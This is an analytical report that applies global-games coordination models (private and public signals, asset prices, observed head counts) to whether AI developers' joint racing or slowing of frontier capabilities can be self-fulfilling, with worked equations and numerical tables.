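# Observable rival actions as public signals: can they make AI racing or slowing self-fulfilling?

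## The coordination game and why private information can leave one equilibrium

In a coordination game, each player does better by doing what enough of the others do. The textbook case is a shaky bank, where it makes sense for depositors to leave their money in if most others do, and to withdraw it if most others are withdrawing. Economists call such actions strategic complements, meaning that an action becomes more attractive to each player as more of the others take it. They use these games to study bank runs, currency crises and riots, where the outcome can change abruptly even when the underlying circumstances hardly change.

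AI developers may be in such a game. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study of when competing firms would do this unprompted, points out that each firm may think a rival will press ahead if it slows down. Suppose each developer would pace if enough others did, and would otherwise race (develop at full speed). Its choice then depends on what it expects the others to do, so a joint race and a joint slowdown could each be self-fulfilling.

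Whether racing and slowing are both possible under the same circumstances depends on what the developers know and what they know about each other's knowledge. In the 1990s, economists found that a small amount of private uncertainty can remove one of the two outcomes. That finding is the benchmark for the rest of this report, including the cases where it does not hold because the developers' own behaviour produces a signal that everyone sees.

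### The game

The set-up comes from *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006), which models attacks on a currency peg or some other status quo. Relabelled for AI, the model has many small developers, each of which either slows down or does not. The slowdown holds if the share that slows, $A$, exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and fails otherwise.

| | Slowdown holds ($A > \theta$) | Slowdown fails |
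|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | $1-c$ | $-c$ |
| Developer does not slow | $0$ | $0$ |

The *fundamental*, $\theta$, determines how hard coordination is. At $\theta = 0.3$, a slowdown holds if 30 per cent of developers take part. At $\theta = 0.9$, nearly everyone has to join, perhaps because a few holdouts could push the frontier forward on their own. The cost $c$, between 0 and 1, is what a developer gives up by slowing (revenue, staff, its place in the field), as a fraction of what it gains from taking part in a slowdown that holds. A developer that thinks the slowdown will hold with probability $p$ expects $p(1-c) - (1-p)c = p - c$ from joining. So $c$ is also the break-even probability. At $c = 0.4$, a developer slows if it thinks the slowdown has a better than 40 per cent chance of holding.

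The bottom row contains zeros even though a developer that races through a successful slowdown still lives in a safer world. Angeletos and Werning note that this normalisation doesn't affect behaviour, because a player compares only the two rows within a column, though it does matter for judging who ends up better off. When each developer is too small to change the outcome, slowers and racers get the same safety from a successful slowdown, so it cancels out of the comparison. The "1" in the top row must therefore be something a developer gets *by slowing*, such as standing with regulators and customers or a place in shared safety work. A developer big enough for its own racing to bring back the danger could also count the safety as a benefit of slowing.

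Players may also be tempted to grab the market while others hold back. Suppose racing through a successful slowdown earns a bonus $g$. Slowing then beats racing by $1-c-g$ when the slowdown holds, and loses by $c$ when it fails. As long as $g$ is less than $1-c$, this is the same game with a higher cost, $c/(1-g)$. With $c = 0.4$ and $g = 0.2$, the effective cost is 0.5. Once $g$ passes $1-c$, racing is the better choice whatever the others do, so there is no coordination problem. The game's assumption that slowing is a strategic complement is therefore an assumption about the size of $g$.

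People who model AI races disagree about whether the race has two equilibria. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between states to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint but each wants to race if the other does. That game has two equilibria, like this one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development does pay more in each round whatever the rival does. It earns 2.4 rather than 1 when the rival is safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 when the rival is unsafe. Two safe players expect more than two unsafe ones only over the whole game, once the accumulated risk to each player can exceed about 13 per cent.

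Repetition may soften the conflict, because threats of retaliation and promises of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). All of these works choose their payoffs by argument, so they show what would follow if developers had those payoffs but leave open which payoffs developers have. The symmetric game also gives every developer the same $c$. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that, at least for states. A frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

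### Two outcomes when everyone knows θ

Suppose $c = 0.4$ and $\theta = 0.7$, and every developer knows both numbers. If all slow, then $A = 1$, the slowdown holds, and each developer gets 0.6. A developer that chose not to slow would get 0 instead. If none slow, then $A = 0$, the slowdown fails, and each developer gets 0. A developer that slowed alone would get $-0.4$. Both "all slow" and "none slow" are therefore equilibria, meaning that no developer can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The same holds for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

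Outside that range, the others' behaviour does not matter. Below 0, the slowdown holds even if nobody volunteers, as it might if governments imposed one, so slowing is the better choice. At 1 or above, it fails even if everyone in the game joins, perhaps because an outsider is racing. The uniqueness result depends on these extremes.

The argument for two equilibria assumes that $\theta$ is *common knowledge*, which is stronger than assuming that each developer knows $\theta$. Common knowledge means that everyone knows $\theta$, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Without it, a developer cannot be sure that the others see the same game and will all settle on the same one of its two outcomes.

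### What private signals do

Now suppose that nobody observes $\theta$ directly. Each developer $i$ instead gets a *private signal* $x_i$, equal to $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The noise is independent across developers. The signal could be the developer's own research results or its own estimate of how fast holdouts could move. Before seeing its signal, each developer considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. A game like this, in which each player sees a slightly different signal of the state of the world, is called a *global game*.

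Even very small noise in private signals can prevent common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1998) show this in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, where signals can miss the truth by at most a fixed amount, and the same argument applies here. Suppose signals can be off by at most 0.01 and a developer's signal is 0.70. The developer knows that a slowdown is feasible ($\theta < 1$), because any signal below 0.99 guarantees that. Others' signals can differ from its own by up to 0.02, so it needs a signal below 0.97 to know that everyone else knows it too. To know that everyone knows that everyone knows, it needs a signal below 0.95. The threshold falls by 0.02 with each further layer and reaches 0.69 at the sixteenth, which is below the developer's signal. The feasibility of a slowdown is therefore not common knowledge, even if every developer is certain of it.

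A developer whose signal lies far below 0 slows whatever it expects others to do. One with a slightly higher signal knows that a certain share of the others will slow for this reason, which may be enough to make it slow too. The same reasoning runs downward from developers with signals far above 1, who never slow. The two chains meet at a single cutoff $x^*$, and developers slow only if their signals are below it. Economists call this rule a threshold strategy.

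We can find where they meet by asking what share of the others has a lower signal than a developer whose signal is exactly $x^*$. The developer cannot infer its rank from its signal, so every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, call this a Laplacian belief. The developers with lower signals are the ones that slow, so $A$ is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let $\theta^*$ be the critical fundamental, the highest $\theta$ at which the slowdown survives. At that point the share slowing is $\theta^*$, and the slowdown holds whenever $A$ exceeds $\theta^*$, which has probability $1-\theta^*$. The cutoff developer is indifferent, so this probability must equal $c$, and therefore $\theta^* = 1-c$.

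### Adding a public signal

Developers also all see a *public signal* $z$, equal to $\theta$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_z$, and they all know that everyone sees it. For now, the signal comes from outside the game, like a published assessment. For a given $z$, an equilibrium must meet two conditions.

The critical fundamental is the first. At $\theta = \theta^*$ the share of developers with signals below the cutoff must be just what the slowdown needs:

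$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x^*-\theta^*}{\sigma_x}\right)=\theta^*$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the fraction of a bell curve lying below a point. The other condition concerns the indifferent developer. Having seen $x^*$ and $z$, it must think the slowdown exactly as likely to hold as the cost requires:

$$\Pr(\theta\le\theta^*\mid x^*,z)=c$$

This developer's best estimate of $\theta$ is an average of $x^*$ and $z$, weighted by their precisions $1/\sigma_x^2$ and $1/\sigma_z^2$. Solving the first condition for $x^*$ and substituting it into the second leaves one equation in $\theta^*$:

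$$\Phi^{-1}(\theta^*)-\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_z^2}\,\theta^*=\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_z^2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-c)-\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_z^2}\,z$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number once $z$ is known, so the question is how often the left-hand side passes through it. The term $\Phi^{-1}(\theta^*)$ always rises, and its slope is never less than $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.51, which it reaches at $\theta^* = 1/2$. The other term pulls the slope down by $\sigma_x/\sigma_z^2$. If this ratio is no larger than $\sqrt{2\pi}$, the left-hand side never turns down and there is one solution for every $z$. If the ratio is larger, the curve dips in the middle, and for some values of $z$ there are three solutions. So there is a unique equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if and only if

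$$\sigma_x\le\sigma_z^2\sqrt{2\pi}$$

This is the Morris–Shin condition in the form Angeletos and Werning give it. They count only equilibria in threshold strategies, but they note that when the public signal comes from outside the game, uniqueness within that class means uniqueness overall. Because $\sigma_z$ is squared, halving the public noise from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the upper limit on private noise for uniqueness to a quarter, from about 0.10 to about 0.025.

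Better private evidence removes the second equilibrium because it leaves developers less able to predict one another, even though it brings each of them closer to knowing $\theta$ outright. "All slow" and "none slow" can both be equilibria only if each developer can forecast what the rest will do, and the public signal $z$ makes this possible because everyone sees it. As private signals sharpen, developers rely on them more and on $z$ less. Private signals differ from one developer to the next, so even with a very good estimate of $\theta$, a developer near the cutoff cannot tell whether most others are just above or just below it, and has almost no idea what $A$ will be.

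The ratio $\sigma_x/\sigma_z^2$ measures fairly directly how much a developer can learn about its rank from the public signal. If the public signal $z$ differs from a developer's private signal $x$, and private evidence is more precise, the developer moves its estimate of $\theta$ from $x$ towards $z$ by roughly $(\sigma_x^2/\sigma_z^2)(z-x)$. To work out its rank among the others, it compares that shift with the spread of their signals, $\sigma_x$. Dividing the shift by the spread gives $(\sigma_x/\sigma_z^2)(z-x)$. When the ratio is small, the developer learns almost nothing about its rank from the public signal, and it again believes that every share is equally likely.

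Public evidence can thus affect people's actions more than its information content alone would. In a closely related investment game, Morris and Shin find that this extra influence is greatest just before the point where multiple equilibria appear. As an example, they cite Michael Chwe's work on Super Bowl advertising, which costs unusually much per viewer. The advertisers that pay this premium sell things people want partly because others have them, such as a computer with network effects. Each Super Bowl viewer knows that everyone else saw the advertisement too.

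### The outcome at c = 0.4

The following values of $\theta^*$ solve the combined equation for $c = 0.4$ and $\sigma_z = 0.2$. The public signal is 0.6 in one column and a less favorable 0.8 in the other.

| Private noise $\sigma_x$ | $\sigma_x/\sigma_z^2$ | $\theta^*$ if $z = 0.6$ | $\theta^*$ if $z = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.004, 0.56 or 0.99 | close to 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
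| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Suppose the truth is $\theta = 0.7$ and the public signal is 0.6. In the top row, where private evidence is no better than public, the slowdown can hold or fail with the same payoffs and evidence, depending on what developers expect. If they expect the critical value to be 0.99, practically all of them slow and the slowdown holds, but if they expect 0.004, practically none do and it fails.

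With private noise at 0.05, there is only one critical value $\theta^*$ for each public signal $z$. A pessimistic signal still lowers it from 0.61 to 0.41, so a slowdown at $\theta = 0.5$ that would otherwise have held fails. With private noise at 0.01, the public signal barely matters. As private noise vanishes, $\theta^*$ approaches $1-c = 0.6$ for every $z$, and the slowdown holds if $\theta$ is below 0.6 and fails if it is above.

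The slowdown therefore fails at $\theta = 0.7$, even though full participation would have exceeded the required 70 per cent and earned each developer 0.6 instead of 0. By the end, almost every developer has strong evidence that the slowdown was feasible. But a developer at the cutoff, with no idea how many others will join, gives it only a $1-0.7 = 30$ per cent chance of success and would need a 40 per cent chance to join. A unique equilibrium need not be a good one, and here private information removes the equilibrium a planner would have picked. Lowering the cost of slowing to $c = 0.2$ would raise the critical value to 0.8, and the same slowdown would succeed.

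### Where the result comes from

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, introduced global games and proved that with two players and two actions, players must choose the "risk-dominant" equilibrium as noise vanishes. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Morris and Shin extended the argument to a large population of currency speculators in 1998. Their main theorem, that the peg has a single critical fundamental, stands, but their formula for its value as noise vanishes was wrong. The formula assumed that the speculator at the cutoff thinks the peg has a one-half probability of collapsing. Morris and Shin corrected it in a later survey and credited Frank Heinemann with finding the error. The correct probability depends on how many speculators an attack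 needs, just as the cutoff developer's probability is $1-\theta^*$ rather than one half.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended uniqueness to any number of players and actions, but warned that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the noise. The two-action game used here, where all developers have the same payoffs, does not have this problem.

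A more serious problem is that the limit shrinks private noise while holding public noise fixed. That assumption is reasonable if the public signal comes from outside the game, but much less so if developers produce it themselves by acting on their private evidence.

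## How prices that pool private information restore multiple equilibria

Markets routinely make private evidence public. People trade on what they know, their trades move the price, and everyone can see the price. In a comment on Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Andrew Atkeson (2001) argued that this is a problem for the uniqueness result.

Atkeson's example is a crowd facing riot police. If enough people riot, they overwhelm the police and each rioter gets loot. If too few do, the police arrest them. Each person has a private signal of how strong the police are. He adds a traded asset whose payout depends on the claims against the local property insurer, which will be large if the crowd wins and small if the police win. Trading continues until people decide whether to riot.

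If the market prices this asset correctly, it has one price when the riot will succeed and another when it will fail. Everyone can infer the outcome from the price, so nobody has a reason to act on a private signal, and either everyone riots or nobody does. The argument for a single cutoff requires people to hold different beliefs, so it no longer applies. When the police are of middling strength, either price would prove correct, because everyone would riot if the price indicated success and stay home if it indicated failure. If the market doesn't price the asset correctly, we need an explanation of why trading fails to pool what people know.

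Atkeson conceded that rioters seldom consult asset prices. But currency traders see forward rates and option prices when they decide whether to attack a peg, and depositors can look up their bank's share price. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be a heavily traded prediction market on whether a slowdown will hold.

Hélène Rey, who also commented on the paper, pointed out that a game can approach common knowledge through more precise private signals, which lead to one equilibrium, or through more precise public signals, which lead to several. When prices pool private evidence, both kinds of signal become more precise together, so the number of equilibria depends on which improves faster.

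### The talk show

Angeletos and Werning took up the problem with models in which public evidence comes from private evidence but stays noisy, so that common knowledge never returns. Their simplest example has no market. A talk show picks $N$ players at random, and they broadcast their signals to everyone else. The average of $N$ independent signals has noise $\sigma_z = \sigma_x/\sqrt{N}$, so better private evidence now means better public evidence too. Putting this into the uniqueness condition, $\sigma_x \le \sigma_z^2\sqrt{2\pi}$, gives

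$$\sigma_x \le \frac{\sigma_x^2}{N}\sqrt{2\pi} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sigma_x \ge \frac{N}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

There are therefore multiple equilibria whenever $\sigma_x$ is below $N/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is about 0.40 with one guest and about 2 with five. Only very noisy private signals exceed even the lower limit, since the values of $\theta$ that matter run only from 0 to 1. With $\sigma_x = 0.4$, a developer whose signal is 0.5 can conclude only that $\theta$ probably lies between −0.3 and 1.3. Unless private signals are at least that noisy, one broadcast by one developer makes both a joint race and a joint slowdown possible again.

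The example assumes that guests report honestly and that listeners believe them, which is a strong assumption for competitors. Traders reveal their evidence by betting on it, so they don't have to report it honestly.

### An asset that pays θ

In the market model, developers first trade an asset that pays $\theta$, so it is worth more the harder a slowdown is. They then see the price and decide whether to slow. Trading profits and the payoffs from slowing are separate, so the market affects the slowdown only through the information in its price.

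A trader with signal $x$ who faces price $p$ buys more when the expected profit is larger and less when the risk is larger. If $\gamma$ measures the trader's aversion to risk, the amount bought is

$$k=\frac{E[\theta\mid x,p]-p}{\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}[\theta\mid x,p]}=\frac{x-p}{\gamma\sigma_x^2}$$

The price's precision has dropped out of the right-hand side. A more informative price leads traders to put less weight on their private signals, which reduces their expected profit, but it also lowers their risk, and the two effects cancel. The size of their bets still depends on private noise. If $\sigma_x$ halves, traders bet four times as much on the same gap between signal and price.

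When we add up all the traders, their individual errors wash out, and total demand is $(\theta-p)/(\gamma\sigma_x^2)$. If everyone knew the supply of the asset, they could work backwards from the price to $\theta$ exactly, and Atkeson's problem would return. Angeletos and Werning therefore make supply random, a device they take from Grossman and Stiglitz. Supply is $\sigma_\varepsilon\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal shock that nobody observes. It could stand for people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to $\theta$. Setting demand equal to supply gives

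$$p=\theta-\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon\sigma_x^2\,\varepsilon$$

The price is thus a public signal of $\theta$ with noise $\sigma_p=\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon\sigma_x^2$. A high price may mean that a slowdown is hard, or just that the asset is scarce that day. In the second stage, $p$ takes the place of the public signal $z$, and putting $\sigma_p$ into the uniqueness condition shows that there are multiple equilibria when

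$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x^3<\frac{1}{\gamma^2\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Less noise of either kind now favours multiple equilibria, whereas with a fixed public signal, less private noise made them less likely. The table compares the three cases by the ratio $\sigma_x/\sigma_z^2$ (or $\sigma_x/\sigma_p^2$ for the price), which must exceed 2.51 for multiple equilibria to exist. The last column sets $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon=5$, so all three cases have the same public noise when $\sigma_x=0.2$.

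| Private noise $\sigma_x$ | Public noise fixed at 0.2 | One talk-show guest | Asset price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 20 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 100 | 40,000 |

As private evidence improves down the table, the game with a fixed public signal goes from several equilibria to one, while the other two games go from one to several.

Better private evidence still makes developers harder to predict. But they also trade more aggressively on it, so random supply moves the price less and the price becomes a better guide to what everyone else believes. When private noise halves, public noise would have to fall by about 30 per cent to keep the ratio constant, but in this market it falls by 75 per cent.

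More generally, multiple equilibria return as private noise approaches zero if public noise falls faster than the square root of private noise. Angeletos and Werning expect the link between private and public precision to be very robust, but not the strength of that link. In a market with enough additional noise, public noise can fall too slowly to meet this condition.

As either source of noise vanishes, the slowdown can hold or fail at every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, with precise private evidence and a fixed public signal, the slowdown held only below $\theta=0.6$. When the price is observable, the slowdown can also hold at $\theta=0.7$, but it can now fail at $\theta=0.3$, where it had been safe.

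AI developers mostly don't trade assets whose value depends on one another's restraint, but in the 2004 working paper, Angeletos and Werning note that the traders and the players can be different people, provided that the players see the price. The result then holds only if the traders' evidence improves along with the players'. If developers learn a great deal from their own research while investors learn nothing new, the price stays as noisy as before, and better private evidence leaves one equilibrium, as in the first column of the table.

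### When the payoff depends on the slowdown

The value of a chipmaker's shares would presumably depend on how many developers slowed, and only indirectly on how many were needed. Angeletos and Werning's second model covers this kind of asset, with a payoff of $-\Phi^{-1}(A)$. The payoff is zero if half the developers slow, rises without limit as fewer do, and falls without limit as more do. Angeletos and Werning chose this formula because it keeps all the signals normally distributed.

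Seeing the price is now equivalent to seeing $\theta$ with noise $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon\sigma_x$, and there are multiple equilibria when

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x<\frac{1}{\gamma^2\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Where multiple equilibria arise depends on what the asset pays. If it pays $\theta$, only one price clears the market for given values of $\theta$ and the supply shock, but developers who see that price can still coordinate on either slowing or racing. If its payoff depends on the slowdown, the market can clear at several prices, but developers who see any given price have only one sensible way to act.

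Prices can restore multiple equilibria because they affect the asset's payoff. A high price discourages developers from slowing, and the asset pays more when fewer slow. If the increase in payoff outweighs the increase in price, demand rises with the price over some range, and the demand curve can then cross supply three times.

For example, if $c=0.4$, $\theta=0.7$, $\sigma_x=0.1$, $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon=1$ and the supply shock is zero, the market can clear at a price of 13.6, −0.8 or −6.4 (prices can be negative because the payoff can be). At 13.6 practically nobody slows and the slowdown fails. At −0.8 about 80 per cent slow, which is enough for the slowdown to succeed, and at −6.4 practically everyone does. Investors who pay 13.6 because they expect a race turn out to be right, as do investors who pay −6.4 because they expect a slowdown, and in both cases the asset pays what they expected.

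Once the price is given, each developer's choice is determined. In the limit where the noise goes to zero, for example, the price reveals $A$ exactly and a developer's own signal reveals $\theta$, so the developer only has to check which is larger. There are multiple equilibria only because the market can settle on more than one price.

It would be hard to tell whether a real market was behaving this way or only reflecting news. If chip shares rose and developers then raced, investors might have learned that a slowdown was infeasible, or their expectation that it would fail might have caused it to fail. Angeletos and Werning give the example of Argentina in 2001, where the forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits deteriorated steadily and publicly through the year before the devaluation and default. The episode shows that people watch such indicators closely in a crisis, but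 it can't show that a different price would have led to a different outcome.

### More volatility with a single equilibrium

Less noise can make outcomes more erratic even where there is only one equilibrium. Let $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the highest $\theta$ at which the slowdown holds when the supply shock is $\varepsilon$. Substituting the price into the equilibrium condition gives

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-c)+\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_p}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

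The supply shock is unrelated to how hard a slowdown is, but it affects the outcome with a weight of $\sigma_x/\sigma_p$. For the asset that pays $\theta$, this weight is $1/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon\sigma_x)$, which grows as either kind of noise shrinks.

With $c=0.4$ and $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon=5$, as before, the equilibrium is unique as long as $\sigma_x$ is above about 0.25. When private noise is 0.6, supply shocks of one standard deviation in either direction move the critical value between 0.47 and 0.73. When it is 0.3, they move the critical value between 0.36 and 0.83. A slowdown at $\theta=0.4$ therefore survives either shock when the noise is 0.6, but fails after a one-standard-deviation shortage of the asset when the noise is 0.3. The shortage raises the price, and developers take the high price as a sign that a slowdown is hard.

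When developers have better private information, the price contains smaller errors, but developers rely on it so much more that these smaller errors have a larger effect. If the public signal's precision is fixed instead, the weight on its error is $\sigma_x/\sigma_z$, which shrinks as private evidence improves.

For the asset whose payoff depends on the slowdown, the weight is $1/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon)$. Private noise no longer matters, but less random supply still makes the outcome more sensitive to the remaining shocks. Angeletos and Werning found numerical cases in which less random supply also made the price more volatile, although in the model where the asset pays $\theta$, it always makes the price less volatile.

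These results make the number of equilibria somewhat less important than it first appears. Angeletos and Werning treat multiplicity as the extreme case of rising sensitivity to small shocks. An observer who saw a slowdown collapse over trivial market news could not easily tell whether developers had switched equilibria or overreacted within one.

*Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013) shows that these games still yield some useful predictions that hold in every equilibrium. The same predictions cannot be derived from the versions with common knowledge.

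### When the price is also a cost

Traders in a currency crisis trade at the price they observe, unlike the agents in Angeletos and Werning's second stage. *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski, 2005) models traders who choose between a domestic bond, which pays an interest rate $r$, and a dollar, which gains 1 if the central bank devalues and nothing if it doesn't. The interest rate adjusts until traders hold all the bonds on offer.

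That rate is the cost of attacking the currency, since a trader who buys dollars gives up $r$. High rates are also politically and economically painful for the central bank. Finally, the rate pools traders' private evidence about $\theta$, the strength of the bank's commitment to the peg.

Suppose first that high interest rates make the bank give up the peg, so that it devalues whenever $r$ reaches $\theta$. A trader who sees $r$ then only has to guess how strong the bank is, not what other traders will do. There can still be two self-fulfilling outcomes. At a low rate, the peg looks safe, so traders are happy to hold bonds and the rate stays low. At a high rate, traders expect a devaluation and prefer dollars even though bonds pay more, so the rate has to stay high.

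This source of multiplicity barely depends on the information the interest rate reveals. Hellwig and colleagues show that it survives when bond supply is so erratic that the rate reveals nothing, provided private signals are precise enough. If bond supply also doesn't respond to the rate, their condition requires private noise below about 0.40. In the talk show and both asset markets, by contrast, multiple equilibria disappear if the public signal is noisy enough.

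The slowdown game is closer to the case in which the bank devalues because it has lost too many reserves. Traders then care how many others are buying dollars, and a high interest rate is evidence that many are. But traders also earn more by staying in bonds when the rate is high, which discourages the attack. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the supply of bonds responds to the rate.

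If bond supply doesn't respond at all, traders as a group must hold all the existing bonds. This fixes how many dollars they can buy, so there is only one equilibrium. If supply responds strongly, a small rise in the rate accompanies a large loss of reserves, so the rate is very informative but costs attackers little. Multiple equilibria then return when private signals are precise and supply shocks are small. In the limit, the rate hardly moves and matters only for the information it carries, and the condition for uniqueness has the same form as Angeletos and Werning's.

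In the abstract of the 2006 published version, Hellwig and colleagues conclude that the uniqueness results "do not apply to market-based models of currency crises", except in special cases. That conclusion is sweeping for one stylised model, and the case of unresponsive supply is a substantial exception. Outside currency markets, the comparison between prices that players pay and prices they only watch is probably more useful than this conclusion. Hellwig and colleagues suggest that derivatives may destabilise their underlying markets, because derivative prices pool information without making an attack more expensive.

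If the same reasoning holds for AI, a chipmaker's share price could do more to restore multiple equilibria than the rental price of its chips. Both prices may rise when rivals race, revealing that they are racing. But a higher rental price also makes it more expensive for a developer to join the race.

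## How observing others' actions restores multiple equilibria

AI developers learn about one another's restraint mostly by watching one another, not through an asset market. Bank depositors do the same when they see a queue outside a branch, or a news report about one. Angeletos and Werning model this case by dropping the market and giving every player a noisy count of how many others are acting. The result closely resembles the one for an asset whose payoff depends on the slowdown, but the model needs no traders, risk aversion or random supply.

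In earlier economic models of herding, people copy one another because actions reveal private evidence, even though nobody's payoff depends on what the others do. In a coordination game, a developer has a second reason to watch the others. The number of others slowing determines whether the slowdown holds, so the developer would want to know that number even if it already knew $\theta$.

### Reading θ from a head count

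Suppose every developer sees the same reading

$$y=\Phi^{-1}(A)+\sigma_\varepsilon\,\varepsilon$$

where $A$ is the share of developers that slow and $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal error that nobody observes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the share, which lies between 0 and 1, over the whole number line. A share of one half becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1, 98 per cent becomes 2, and 16 per cent becomes −1. On this scale, $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$ is a lot of noise. If exactly half the developers are slowing, an error of one standard deviation makes the share look like 2 per cent or 98 per cent.

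As before, each developer slows if its private signal is below a cutoff, but the cutoff $x^*(y)$ can now depend on the reading. The share of developers with signals below it is

$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x^*(y)-\theta}{\sigma_x}\right)$$

Putting this into the formula for $y$ and rearranging gives

$$x^*(y)-\sigma_x\,y=\theta-\sigma_x\sigma_\varepsilon\,\varepsilon$$

Everyone can calculate the left-hand side, because everyone sees $y$ and knows the rule that the others follow. The right-hand side is $\theta$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma_x\sigma_\varepsilon$. Seeing the head count is therefore equivalent to seeing a public signal of $\theta$ with noise

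$$\sigma_z=\sigma_x\sigma_\varepsilon$$

The share of developers that slow shows how many $\sigma_x$, the unit of private noise, separate $\theta$ from the cutoff. If 84 per cent slow, for instance, $\theta$ must be one $\sigma_x$ below the cutoff. Better private evidence makes $\sigma_x$ smaller, so the same count gives a more precise estimate of $\theta$. When $\theta$ is exactly at the cutoff, half the developers slow. If $\theta$ is 0.1 higher and the cutoff doesn't move, the share falls to 31 per cent when $\sigma_x=0.2$, but to 2 per cent when $\sigma_x=0.05$, which is easier to detect with a rough count.

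Putting $\sigma_z=\sigma_x\sigma_\varepsilon$ into the Morris–Shin condition shows that there are multiple equilibria when

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x<\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399$$

### Readings that confirm themselves

The multiple equilibria take the same form as they did for the asset whose payoff depends on the slowdown. Each reading leaves developers with only one cutoff, but more than one reading may be possible. In the 2004 working paper, Angeletos and Werning solve the two equilibrium conditions for a given $y$. With $\sigma_z=\sigma_x\sigma_\varepsilon$, their solution simplifies to

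$$\theta^*(y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{y}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-c)\right)$$

$$x^*(y)=\theta^*(y)+\sigma_x\,\Phi^{-1}(\theta^*(y))$$

Every value of $y$ gives exactly one critical fundamental and one cutoff. Without noise, a developer compares the reading with its own signal, as it did with the asset price. But if $\theta$ is 0.6, a reading of "everyone is slowing" makes everyone slow and a reading of "nobody is slowing" makes nobody slow, so either reading is correct once developers have acted on it.

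With noise, we can find out whether several readings are possible by raising $y$ by a small amount and asking how much $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ rises in response. Differentiating the two formulas gives a response of

$$\frac{1+\varphi(u)/\sigma_x}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

per unit of $y$, where $u=\Phi^{-1}(\theta^*(y))$ and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. If the response is always below one, a rise in the reading produces a smaller rise in actual participation, so the feedback dies out and only one reading is consistent with any given $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$. If it exceeds one over some range, participation can feed on itself there, and for some values of $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ three readings are consistent. Since $\varphi$ is at most 0.399, the response can exceed one only if $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x$ is below 0.399, which is the same condition as before.

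### What better private evidence does

The table compares a count with noise $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$ to a signal from outside the game with noise fixed at 0.5, as private noise falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

| | $\sigma_x=0.2$ | $\sigma_x=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the head count as a signal of $\theta$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x$ (several equilibria if below 0.399) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
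| Largest response to a unit rise in $y$ | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Equilibria with the head count | one | several |
| $\sigma_x/\sigma_z^2$ for the outside signal (several if above 2.51) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Equilibria with the outside signal | one | one |

Suppose $c=0.4$, $\theta=0.6$ and the count happens to contain no error. With private noise at 0.2, 66 per cent of developers slow and the slowdown holds. With private noise at 0.05, three outcomes are possible: almost everyone slows, almost nobody does, or about 49 per cent do, which is too few for the slowdown to hold. The 49 per cent outcome is unstable. If the count read slightly higher, more than enough additional developers would slow to justify that reading, and participation would keep rising. If it read slightly lower, participation would start to fall. The other two outcomes would survive a small disturbance.

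With the same costs and no error in the count, several outcomes are possible for any $\theta$ between about 0.41 and 0.70. As either source of noise vanishes, this range widens to the whole interval from 0 to 1, as it did with asset prices.

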